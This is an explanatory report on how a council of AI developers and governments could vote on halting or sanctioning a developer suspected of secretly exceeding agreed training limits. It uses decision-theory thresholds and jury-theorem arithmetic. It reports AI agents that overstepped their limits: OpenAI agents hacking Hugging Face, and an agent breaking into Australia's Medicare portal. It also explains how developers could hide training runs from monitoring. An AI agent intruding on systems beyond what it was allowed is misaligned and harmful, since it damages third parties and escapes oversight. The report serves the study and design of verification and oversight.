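# Voting rules for joint action against AI developers that secretly break safety commitments

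## What is a covert breach, and what would a joint response involve?

A group of AI developers and governments would use voting rules for joint action to decide whether one developer has secretly broken a safety commitment they all accepted, and how to respond. The rules set who votes, how many votes a decision needs, whether one member can block it, and what happens if there are too few votes.

The subject became more practical in September 2026, when the heads of rival AI companies called for slower AI development. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a plan by Dario Amodei, head of the developer Anthropic, for leading developers to agree, with governments' help, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress. Each signatory would be tempted to exceed such limits secretly while the others complied. No joint body appears to have the power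 to halt a developer today, and the White House accord that six technology companies signed that month is voluntary. Most of the evidence on how such a body would behave therefore comes from older fields such as arms control and trade.

### Breach, withdrawal, accident and late disclosure

A covert breach occurs when a developer violates an agreed safety commitment and conceals the violation, which the other members must infer from incomplete evidence.

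A developer that announces it will no longer respect a limit has withdrawn from the commitment. The other members may want to respond, but they don't have to work out what happened. An accident isn't a covert breach at first, because a developer can't conceal what it doesn't know. In July 2026, agents running on experimental models at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. (An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out many-step tasks largely on its own.) According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. An accident can become a covert breach if the agreement obliges members to report such events and the developer finds out but keeps quiet. If the developer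 reports the accident after a delay, the breach is late disclosure instead.

Outsiders may be unable to tell late disclosure from concealment for weeks. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it moved on to the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. There it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions, and it read internal program files and settings. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* shows that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the entry and about a month after discovering it. It sent the notice to a public email inbox for security tips, where staff found it the following afternoon.

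Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but now thought it better to notify people on partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might not have discovered the entry without the email.

This case seems to be an accident followed by late disclosure, not a proven secret breach of a shared commitment. The published accounts mention no safety agreement between OpenAI and Australia that the entry violated. OpenAI reported the entry itself, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes its statement that its models "took actions we did not intend." HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the access broke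 no current law, but that is not a court ruling, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Still, for about a month only OpenAI held the evidence, so Australian officials could not have known whether the company was checking its facts or hoping the matter would never come up.

An allegation from February 2026 comes closer in one respect. California's SB 53, in force since January of that year, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with a "high" cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI gave that rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog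 group, claimed the company had released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the safeguards as applying only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over extended periods), and said its tests had not found such autonomy in the model. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had only proxies for autonomy, not a definitive measure. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

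Unlike the Medicare case, this one involved a written commitment with legal force. But there was very little secrecy, since OpenAI published both the rating and its reading of the framework, and the dispute was largely about what the words meant. The commitment was also OpenAI's own, not one made jointly with other developers. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a similar allegation from September, in which the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised. OpenAI disputes this too, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, so a failure to publish would not be a covert breach.

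### The example council

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, analyse a case with real concealment in it: a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) above an agreed limit on computing power. They expect a cheat to spread the run over many sites, some with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so that inspectors who watch only the largest data centres would miss it. Their proposed check is a form of bookkeeping. Inspectors count the chips. The developer keeps a registry of what the chips did, and inspectors test the registry, partly by re-running some of the declared work. The developer then tries to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. (One chip working for one hour is a chip-hour.)

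The example council is an invented body with eight members: developers A to E and governments 1 to 3. They have agreed on a limit for training runs, and a former employee of developer A tells government 1 that A has exceeded it. A does not vote on its own case, so the seven voters are its four rivals and the three governments.

Developer A has 100,000 chips, so over 90 days it must account for 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours. Its registry covers 186 million, leaving 30 million unaccounted for. A run above the ceiling would take at least 24 million, so the gap is large enough to hide a breach. Idle chips, broken logs and confidential work for customers could also leave a gap of this size, and A says they explain all of it.

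Gaps like A's are to be expected. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computing and could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation. They think five years of serious effort would change that.

### Four decisions

The council has four things to decide about A.

Members can jointly investigate a suspected breach by demanding records, sending inspectors and interviewing staff, which takes some of the developer's time and reveals some of its secrets. They can make a finding, which is a decision that a breach took place. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that a finding has two parts, what the developer did and whether the commitment forbids it, and members may agree on one but not the other. They can order a provisional halt, a short, reversible stop to the suspect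 run while they examine the facts. They can also impose a sanction, a lasting penalty such as a fine, loss of access to chips, or exclusion from the agreement.

A halt may well come before the finding, since it is meant to keep things as they are while the facts are being established. How long that takes depends a lot on the developer's help. The agency that runs the Medicare portal had OpenAI's own description of the flaw and still took until 15 September, five days after the email, to confirm it and take the portal offline. An inquiry into an uncooperative developer would presumably take much longer.

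The council can make two kinds of error. A wrongful halt is action against a developer that kept the commitment, and a missed breach is a failure to act against one that broke it. It makes sense to vote on the four decisions separately because they do very different amounts of damage to an innocent developer. In a single vote on "action against A", a member who only wants to inspect A's records has to cast the same vote as a member who wants a penalty.

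### The measures, and who can carry them out

A council of this kind has no police or data centres, so others must carry out nearly everything it decides. The table lists responses roughly from mild to harsh.

| Measure | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|
| Written request for an explanation | The council asks, developer A answers |
| Inspections, outside evaluators on site, staff interviews | Developer A admits them; a government can compel access where its law allows |
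| Extra monitoring and regular reports | Developer A |
| Published finding of a breach | The council |
| Provisional halt of the suspect run | Developer A stops it; a cloud supplier can suspend rented computing; a government can seek a court order |
| Fines, or court-ordered changes to A's practices | Governments, through regulators and courts |
| Exclusion from the agreement | The other members |
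| Loss of new chips or rented computing | Chip and cloud suppliers, by choice or on a government's order |
| Criminal prosecution | Governments |

Developers can take the milder steps on their own. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow, according to ABC News.

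Governments hold most of the harsh measures, and they tend to act slowly. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which had happened four months earlier. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the state is asking for monitoring systems, secure testing environments and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. A court can act faster in an emergency, but ordinary litigation is too slow for a council to rely on for provisional halts.

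A chip maker that refuses to sell to A slows A's growth but can't stop a run in progress, because A still has the 100,000 chips it already owns. A device attached to the chips might stop the run. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, attached to each chip, that could control which other chips that chip connects to. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing hardware. A cloud supplier can cut a customer off directly, but only if the customer rents its chips from that supplier.

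Exclusion may not be a severe penalty. A loses its vote and any benefits of membership, but it is also no longer bound by the ceiling. If A wanted to exceed the ceiling anyway, exclusion could be close to a reward.

### The voting terms

Each of these has an exact meaning, which the seven voters of the example council can illustrate.

- A *simple majority* is more than half of the votes. Four of seven are enough to open an investigation of A.
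- A *qualified majority* is a required share above half but below all. If the rule is two thirds, a sanction needs five of seven.
- *Unanimity* means that every eligible member must vote in favour. Six votes for a halt and one abstention are not enough.
- *Consensus* means that a decision passes if no member formally objects. If six members speak for the halt and one stays silent, it passes.
- A *veto* is the power of one member to block a decision whatever the others vote. If government 1 has one and uses it, a vote of six to one fails.
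- *Recusal* is the exclusion of a member from a vote in which it has a direct stake. With A out, the council has seven voters instead of eight, and a simple majority falls from five votes to four.
- The *default* is what happens if the required votes are not found. Suppose a halt gets three votes and four members oppose it. If it needs four votes to start, it lapses. If it starts automatically and needs five votes to lift, it goes ahead.

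### Why secrecy makes the rule matter

If A had withdrawn openly, all seven voters would know it and could argue only about the response. After a covert breach, they vote on different evidence. Government 1 has heard the former employee and promised to protect her name. Government 2 has intelligence on A's building of data centres and power supply, which Harack and colleagues say can reveal the broad shape of another party's activities without its cooperation, but it won't show its methods to four private companies. Developer B has heard a rumour from a new recruit. Government 3 has the registry and A's denial. If the rule requires four votes, the members who have seen something may be enough, but if it requires seven, they must also persuade government 3, using evidence they have decent reasons to keep to themselves.

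A has reason to delay whether or not it is guilty. If it is guilty, it wants to finish the run. If it is innocent, it may still want to check its own records first, as OpenAI said it did, and to keep inspectors away from its trade secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a similar conflict for states, where the openness that would prove compliance may also weaken security. Slow cooperation is therefore poor evidence of guilt, but it still uses up the council's time. On four sites with 5,000 chips each, a run of 24 million chip-hours takes 1,200 hours, or 50 days. If the council took 84 days to hear of the run, as Australia did with the Medicare portal, the model would be finished before the council could vote.

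## How strong must the evidence be before the body acts?

The council can't be sure whether developer A exceeded the ceiling. It has a former employee's report, a registry with a gap and A's denial. How likely a breach must be before the council should act depends on how bad it would be to act against A wrongly and how bad it would be to let a real breach go unanswered.

### The evidence threshold

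Let *p* be the probability that A is guilty, *W* the loss from a wrongful halt (any action against an innocent A) and *M* the loss from a missed breach. Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple version. If the council acts, it loses W only if A is innocent, so its expected loss, averaged over both possibilities, is (1 − p) × W. If it does nothing, it loses M only if A is guilty, which makes the expected loss p × M. Acting is better when

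p × M > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W / (W + M).

The right-hand side is the evidence threshold. It is 50% if the two errors are equally bad. It depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

The reasoning comes from legal theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces the use of decision theory for standards of proof to papers by Kaplan (1968) and Cullison (1969). The legal article *Burden of Proof* points out that doctors face the same problem, because whether to treat a patient depends on the chance of illness and on how much the treatment would help a sick person or harm a healthy one.

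For a provisional halt, suppose that W = 1 and M = 9. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. For exclusion from the agreement, suppose that W = 30 and M = 10. The threshold is then 30 / (30 + 10), or 75%. These numbers are invented, but W should be much higher for exclusion because a wrongly excluded A loses its vote and much of its reputation, and the other members lose a developer that was respecting the ceiling. M hardly changes, because an unanswered breach does about the same harm whichever measure the council failed to use. If a halt has already stopped the run, exclusion prevents less harm, so its threshold should be above 75%.

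W is also higher when an action is harder to reverse. If evidence clears A two weeks into a halt, the council can lift the halt and most of the damage ends, but if evidence clears A a year after its exclusion, it may be too late to bring back its staff and customers. A mild action, such as a request for records, might have W = 0.2 and M = 9, so the threshold is about 2%.

A harsh measure doesn't always need strong evidence, though, because M can be large too. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses a proposal for states to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Wrongful sabotage could start a conflict, but a government that expected the rival to dominate the world might still act on a modest probability. The council's measures are much milder, and it seems reasonable to assume that for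 them W grows faster than M.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* raises the alternative view that a juror's job is to get at the truth, not to minimise losses. That view fits a finding fairly well but a halt badly, because a council that halts A at 34% isn't claiming that A is guilty. The council should probably say so in its order.

### What one accusation is worth

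Before the report, the council thought there was a 5% chance (the prior) that A was secretly exceeding the ceiling. The council judges that such a report is ten times more likely if A is guilty than if A is innocent.

If 1,000 developers are in A's position, 50 of them guilty and 950 innocent, and insiders report 40% of the guilty ones and 4% of the innocent ones, the council receives 20 true reports and 38 false ones. A reported developer then has a 20 in 58 chance of being guilty, or about 34%. Bayes' rule gives the same result by multiplying the prior odds of guilt by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the developer is guilty than if it is innocent. Here the prior odds are 1 to 19 and the ratio is 10, so the new odds are 10 to 19.

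The 34% probability that A is guilty is well above the 10% threshold for a halt but far below the 75% threshold for exclusion. Halting has an expected loss of 0.66 × 1 = 0.66, compared with 0.34 × 9 ≈ 3.1 for doing nothing. Excluding A has an expected loss of about 20, compared with 3.4 for leaving A in. To justify exclusion, the council would need further, independent evidence that is nearly six times as likely if A is guilty as if A is innocent.

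Two thirds of the halts ordered on evidence like this would hit innocent developers. These halts are still justified under the formula because a missed breach does nine times as much harm as a wrongful halt. But W, the harm from a wrongful halt, has to include the damage that repeated false alarms would do to the council's reputation.

The prior matters as much as the report. With a prior of 1%, the same report raises the probability of a violation to only 9%, just short of the halt threshold. With a prior of 20%, it raises the probability to 71%, almost enough for exclusion. A's denial barely changes these figures, since A would deny the charge whether or not it was true.

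The probability must also cover both parts of a finding: what A did and whether the commitment forbids it. If the council is 90% sure of the first and 60% sure of the second, the probability of a breach is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. A dispute over wording, like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, can therefore keep a case below the exclusion threshold even when hardly anyone doubts the facts.

### How each kind of evidence can mislead

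**Whistleblowers** are probably the best source on a covert breach. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) argues that employees and contractors are likely to observe many AI risks before auditors or regulators can. But whistleblowers often face retaliation, so silence from A's staff is weak evidence of innocence. A report can also be wrong. The former employee may have mistaken a customer's large job for a training run, or she may hold a grudge. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels, including anonymous ones, for reporting secret projects. These channels should bring in more reports, but the council can't easily ask an anonymous source what she was in a position to see.

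A known threshold can also make reports less reliable. If one report is enough to halt a competitor, A's rivals have a reason to encourage reports. Suppose false reports become five times as common, so that insiders report 20% of innocent developers instead of 4%. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2, and the probability that the accused developer broke its commitments is then 9.5%, which no longer justifies a halt.

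**Chip and power records** are harder to invent, but their value depends on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, which is about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Large sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment, but a data centre with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. One image classifier they cite detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. If A spread its run over four undeclared sites with 5,000 H100s each, every site would draw about 5 megawatts and might well go undetected.

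A could get the chips for such sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner. A registry covers only the chips A declared, so even a complete one would leave some doubt about A.

Power data can also make innocent operators look suspicious. Data centres draw a high, constant load, but so do cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 with up to 500 megawatts each. At a declared site, inspectors can't tell from the load whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, and Scher and Thiergart say that distinguishing such workloads is "likely difficult" when the operator is trying to deceive. The signal is also getting weaker. They estimate that chip performance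 per watt grows about 1.6 times a year, so a run that draws 10 megawatts today would draw about 4 in two years.

Inspections are good at confirming what a developer has declared but much worse at showing that nothing else exists. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof, because a developer can explain what a given team does but can hardly show that no other team is doing forbidden work. Suppose an inspection would uncover 60% of real breaches and A passes. The odds of guilt fall from 10:19 to 4:19, a probability of 17%. That is half the earlier figure but still enough for a halt.

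Refusing to admit inspectors is little better evidence of a violation than cooperating slowly. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers.

When a government has **intelligence it can't share**, the other members have to judge how reliable the government is, because they can't judge the evidence themselves. Suppose government 2 would say it had incriminating intelligence in 80% of cases where A was guilty and in 40% of cases where A was innocent, perhaps because it favours its own companies. Its statement then has a likelihood ratio of 2 for the other members, however good the secret material is. The material may also be getting less reliable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, predicts that AI will flood the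 information environment with disinformation and noise, and that human sources will matter more as a result.

Secrecy also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. If government 2's unnamed source is the former employee who spoke to government 1, the council has one report and a probability of 34%. But if members trust both governments fully and treat the accounts as independent, each with a ratio of 10, they get 84% and may exclude A. Neither government can rule out a shared source without revealing something it promised to keep secret. One remedy might be a trusted official who sees both files and reports only whether the sources are separate.

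Because every kind of evidence has such gaps, a council that insisted on certainty would miss many violations. The forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that a covert Chinese project begun a year before a deal could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving "unambiguous evidence of violation", even against a competent American effort. A reader's comment on *Plan A*, the group's list of research questions, quotes this estimate. An evidence threshold of 10% lets a council respond to ambiguous evidence, but only with a measure it can undo.

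### What waiting is worth

Better evidence usually takes time, and waiting for it is worthwhile if it could change the decision and would arrive before the breach is complete. Arms-control experts use a related concept, "break-out time", for roughly how long a state would need to build a nuclear weapon. Harack and colleagues note that it affects how often inspectors must check. A's equivalent is the 50 days that a forbidden run would take on 20,000 chips.

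Suppose re-running some of A's declared work would settle the matter in 14 days. The council doesn't know whether there is a forbidden run, or when it began if there is one. If every starting date is equally likely, a run now in progress has a 14 in 50 chance, or 28%, of finishing during the check. Waiting without a halt then has an expected loss of 0.34 × 0.28 × 9, or about 0.87. Halting A during the check has an expected loss of 0.66, so the council should halt A before checking. If the check took only a week, the expected loss from waiting would be about 0.43, and waiting would be better, provided that even a one-week halt would disrupt A enough to keep W at 1.

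The same arithmetic can count against a halt. Suppose the check would take twelve weeks and a halt of that length would cost an innocent A six times as much. The threshold becomes 6 / (6 + 9), or 40%, and a probability of 34% is no longer enough. So the case for a halt depends on how fast the council can investigate, and a guilty developer has a reason to delay the check until a halt looks too expensive. The council could discourage this by excluding from W the cost of any delay that A caused.

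Halting training prevents nothing once the run is complete, so M for that measure falls towards zero and the threshold climbs towards 100%. Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article on lessons from arms control, that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenges, and consequences that increase gradually.

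Exclusion is much less urgent. The run doesn't advance while a halt is in force, so the council can use that time to look for evidence that would raise its confidence from 34% to 75%. Who may order a halt before the members have voted is a separate problem.

### Can anyone put numbers on these losses?

Nobody has measured the harm a wrongful halt would do, and estimates of the harm from a secret training run range from trivial to catastrophic. *Decision Theory and Standards of Proof* describes a similar dispute decades ago between the legal scholars Kaplan and Laurence Tribe, in which critics objected that mathematical techniques could mislead, and even that such precision was incompatible with crucial values of the legal system.

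Courts face the same difficulty, yet they still require stronger evidence in some cases than in others. A civil claim usually needs to be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Nobody arrived at that order by measuring the harm of a wrongful conviction. Governments rank risks in a similar way. According to Harack and colleagues, states waited decades to ban chemical weapons, until they had a way to verify the ban, but accepted a ban on biological weapons without one, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously (in the terms used here, they thought M was small).

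Instead of estimating W and M, the council can also ask whether their ratio is high enough to justify a halt. At a probability of 34%, a halt makes sense if a missed breach is at least 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful halt. Members who disagree about whether the ratio is 5 or 50 may still agree that it is more than 2.

Very large estimates of M need a separate check. If M is more than 19 times W, the threshold falls below 5%, the prior before anyone accused A. A member with such an estimate should want to halt every developer with a similar prior now, without any accusation. If it doesn't, it probably doesn't believe its estimate.

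Another objection is that proof may require more than a high probability, a question Ross (2024) examines through the proof paradox. Suppose 80% of developers in A's position were known to cheat. That is above the 75% threshold for exclusion, yet most people would think it unfair to exclude A because of what others did. Before imposing a lasting sanction, the council could also require some evidence about A itself. A routine inspection doesn't need this safeguard, since inspectors can visit every developer.

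In practice, the thresholds for evidence will be partly political. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Daley points out that neither figure came from a technical expert. Each was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept. The talks failed to ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection. An AI agreement would do better to settle its thresholds before any developer is accused, because the developer's friends and rivals would then want different ones.

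### Why members disagree on the same facts

Members may disagree about a halt even if they all accept the 34%, because they stand to lose different things. The figures below are also invented.

| Member | W | M | Threshold | Halt at 34%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival that gains customers while A is idle | 0.25 | 9 | 3% | Yes |
| Government with no stake in A | 1 | 9 | 10% | Yes |
| Government whose economy depends on A | 6 | 9 | 40% | No |
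| Rival that fears false accusations against itself | 9 | 9 | 50% | No |

A member that would profit from a halt may find this awkward to admit and prefer to argue about the evidence. The government that depends on A will stress that customer work could explain the gap in the registry, while the first rival will call that explanation far-fetched. Daley describes a similar dispute in the test-ban debate. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Both sides had real technical arguments, and the science alone didn't settle which standard to adopt.

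How a council should combine these judgements depends on its voting rule, but more evidence can reduce the disagreement. One more independent piece of evidence, only twice as likely if the developer is guilty as if it is innocent, would raise the probability of guilt from 34% to 51%. All four members in the table would then favour a halt.

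## How many members should have to agree?

More evidence can bring the council's members closer to agreement, but it will rarely make them unanimous, so the council needs a way to turn seven judgements into one decision. The votes are also evidence. If five members who separately investigated developer A think it exceeded the ceiling, A is more likely to be guilty than if only three think so. The number of votes a measure should need therefore depends on how much evidence a given tally provides.

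For now, assume that every member votes as it judges, though a member may have reasons not to.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. It concerns a group voting between two answers, one of which is correct. If each member independently has the same probability of being right, and that probability is above one half, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching certainty (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021).

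Majority votes err less often as more members take part, provided that members vote independently and each is right more often than not. If each member is right 80% of the time, one member errs in 20% of cases, a majority vote among three errs in 10.4%, and a majority vote among seven errs in 3.3%.

The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether A trained a model above the ceiling. The question of whether an ambiguous rule forbids what A did may not have one, and the question of how large a fine A deserves probably doesn't. So the theorem is most useful for the factual part of a finding.

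### What each majority catches and misses

Suppose each of the seven voters is right 80% of the time, whether or not A is guilty. Each then votes against a guilty A 80% of the time and against an innocent A 20% of the time. The 80% figure is invented, but it is roughly consistent with research on courts. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) uses estimates that an eyewitness at a police line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, a ratio of about four to one, the same as 80 to 20. For juries it uses 75% and 14%.

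The chance that at least four of the seven vote against a guilty A is a binomial sum, which adds up the chances of exactly four, five, six and seven correct votes:

35 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2³ + 21 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 + 0.8⁷ = 0.115 + 0.275 + 0.367 + 0.210 = 0.967.

The 35 is the number of ways to choose which four members are right, and the 21 and the 7 are the corresponding numbers for five and six members. Swapping 0.8 and 0.2 gives the chance of a wrongful finding, which requires at least four members to be mistaken.

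| Votes required | Breaches caught | Wrongful findings against innocent developers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 99.5% | 14.8% |
| 4 of 7 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 85.2% | 0.5% |
| 6 of 7 | 57.7% | 0.04% |
| 7 of 7 | 21.0% | 0.001% |

Requiring five votes instead of four cuts wrongful findings by a factor of seven, and the council still catches most breaches. Under a unanimity rule, the council almost never finds against an innocent developer, but it misses nearly four in five breaches, even though every member is honest and fairly well informed.

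### From a tally to a probability of guilt

A vote against A is four times as likely if A is guilty (80% versus 20%), so it multiplies the odds of guilt by four, and a vote to clear A divides them by four. In a four-to-three vote against A, three votes on each side cancel out, leaving one vote against A. The prior odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. A five-to-two vote leaves three votes against A, which multiply the prior odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The odds become 64 to 19, a probability of about 77%.

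The evidence threshold was 10% for a provisional halt and 75% for exclusion. Four votes are therefore enough for a halt and five for exclusion. Three votes imply only 1.3%, which justifies neither. This is the basic case for requiring different majorities for different measures.

The calculation starts from the 5% prior, not the 34% the council reached after the former employee's report, because the seven judgements already reflect what the members know, including that report. Starting from 34% would count the report twice and give a probability of 68% after a four-to-three vote.

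Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations*, derived the best rule in general form. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, describe it as a weighted vote. Each member's weight reflects its ability, and the committee acts if the total weight in favour passes a threshold that depends on the prior and on how harmful each of the two errors would be. If all members are equally able, the rule becomes a required number of votes.

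The threshold itself is easy to work out. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, give a formula which, in the terms used here, tells the council to act if the members' combined evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by more than

(W / M) × (odds of innocence before the vote).

W is again the loss from a wrongful action and M the loss from a missed breach. The threshold is W/M × 19. For a halt, this is 1/9 × 19, or about 2.1, and a vote of four to three is enough because it provides 4. For exclusion, the threshold is 30/10 × 19 = 57, and a vote of five to two is enough because it provides 64.

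The formula also shows when a simple majority is a sensible default. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that a simple majority minimises errors if both answers are equally likely beforehand. A halt happens to come close to this balanced case, because guilt is 19 times less likely than innocence but missing it is nine times as bad as a wrongful halt, and the two nearly cancel. For exclusion, both factors raise the required majority, because guilt is unlikely and a wrongful exclusion is the worse error. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, likewise found that the best qualified majority depends on the initial bias towards the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the group.

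Among the rules compared, expected loss is lowest when a halt requires four votes and exclusion requires five. If a wrongful halt counts as a loss of 1, the average loss per case for halts is 0.047 with four votes, 0.071 with five and 0.36 with unanimity. For exclusion, it is 0.97 with four votes, 0.21 with five, 0.22 with six and 0.40 with unanimity. A four-vote rule for exclusion would therefore be worse than never excluding anyone, which gives an average loss of 0.50.

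The choice between a four-vote and a five-vote rule only affects cases where exactly four members vote against A. In those cases, A has a 17% probability of being guilty. The average for all cases with at least four votes against A is about 60%, but it can mislead here because it includes cases with five, six or seven votes.

### How fragile are these numbers?

The result for exclusion is fragile because 77% is only just above the 75% threshold. A halt already in force would raise that threshold, and at 80% the council would need six votes. The result depends even more on the members' accuracy. The table gives the probability of guilt after each tally, again from a 5% prior.

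| Vote against A | Members right 60% of the time | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 7% | 11% | 17% | 32% |
| 5 to 2 | 15% | 40% | 77% | 97% |
| 6 to 1 | 29% | 78% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 7 to 0 | 47% | 95% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If members are right only 60% of the time, even a unanimous vote doesn't justify exclusion, and a halt needs five votes. The council could still act if it had better evidence, but no voting rule would replace that evidence. The four-vote rule for a halt depends less on members' exact accuracy, since it holds at any accuracy above about 68%.

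The strength of the evidence depends on the lead (votes for minus votes against), not on the share of votes. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. After a vote of eight to six, the chance is 84.5%, the same as if only two advisers had voted and both had agreed.

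A two-thirds rule requires a vote of at least 5 to 2 with seven voters, a lead of three, but 14 to 7 with 21 voters, a lead of seven. A lead of seven is as strong as a unanimous vote of the original council. If more governments join and the fraction stays the same, the council will need far more evidence to exclude anyone, perhaps unintentionally. A council that expects to grow could avoid this by writing the rule as a lead, such as "at least three more votes for than against", as long as the new members judge independently.

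Split votes are also normal. If seven independent voters are each right 80% of the time, at least two will end up on each side in 42% of cases. Seven competent members will often split five to two over a real breach, though A might present such a vote as a sign that the case was weak.

### What exactly should members vote on?

A member whose own evidence points to a breach, but who knows nothing about the other members' evidence, should think there is a 17% chance that A is guilty. That member would honestly vote against excluding A. If all seven members were in this position, the motion would fail by seven votes to none, even though their combined evidence implies a 99.9% chance that A is guilty.

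The council can avoid this by voting in two steps. Members first declare whether their own evidence points towards a breach or away from it. After seeing the tally, they vote on the measure. The agreement could instead omit the second step and let the tally determine which measures are available.

Even then, a yes-or-no vote throws information away. Ben-Yashar and Danziger point out that a member who is 51% sure casts the same vote as one who is 99% sure. They would have each member report a probability, from which the group works out how strong that member's evidence is and multiplies the strengths together. Say three members have strong evidence against A, ten times as likely if A is guilty, while four have weak evidence in its favour, 1.5 times as likely if A is innocent. A vote fails by three to four. But the combined evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by 10³ / 1.5⁴, or about 198,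 and the probability is 91%. No member on its own would have put it above 34%. (Averaging the seven reported probabilities would be a mistake, as it gives only 17%.)

Ben-Yashar and Danziger prove that voting matches the best possible rule only if each member's evidence has just two possible strengths, or three if members may abstain. Real evidence varies much more. But their proof also assumes that members all want the same outcome and so have no reason to exaggerate, which is a strong assumption to make about A's rivals. A ballot with a few grades, such as weak or strong evidence in either direction, would probably keep much of the benefit of reporting how strong the evidence is, while limiting how far one member could exaggerate.

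### Seven votes on one report

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose all seven members rely solely on one intelligence report, which is right 80% of the time. They will all vote the same way, so whether the rule requires four votes, five or seven, the council catches 80% of breaches and wrongly condemns 20% of innocent developers. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* makes the general point that, without independence, the correct side may win no more often than a single voter is right, however many people vote. If the votes were independent, a unanimous finding of a breach would be 99.9% likely to be correct. Here it is only 17% likely to be correct, the same as one member's judgement. A 17% probability would still justify a halt, but not exclusion.

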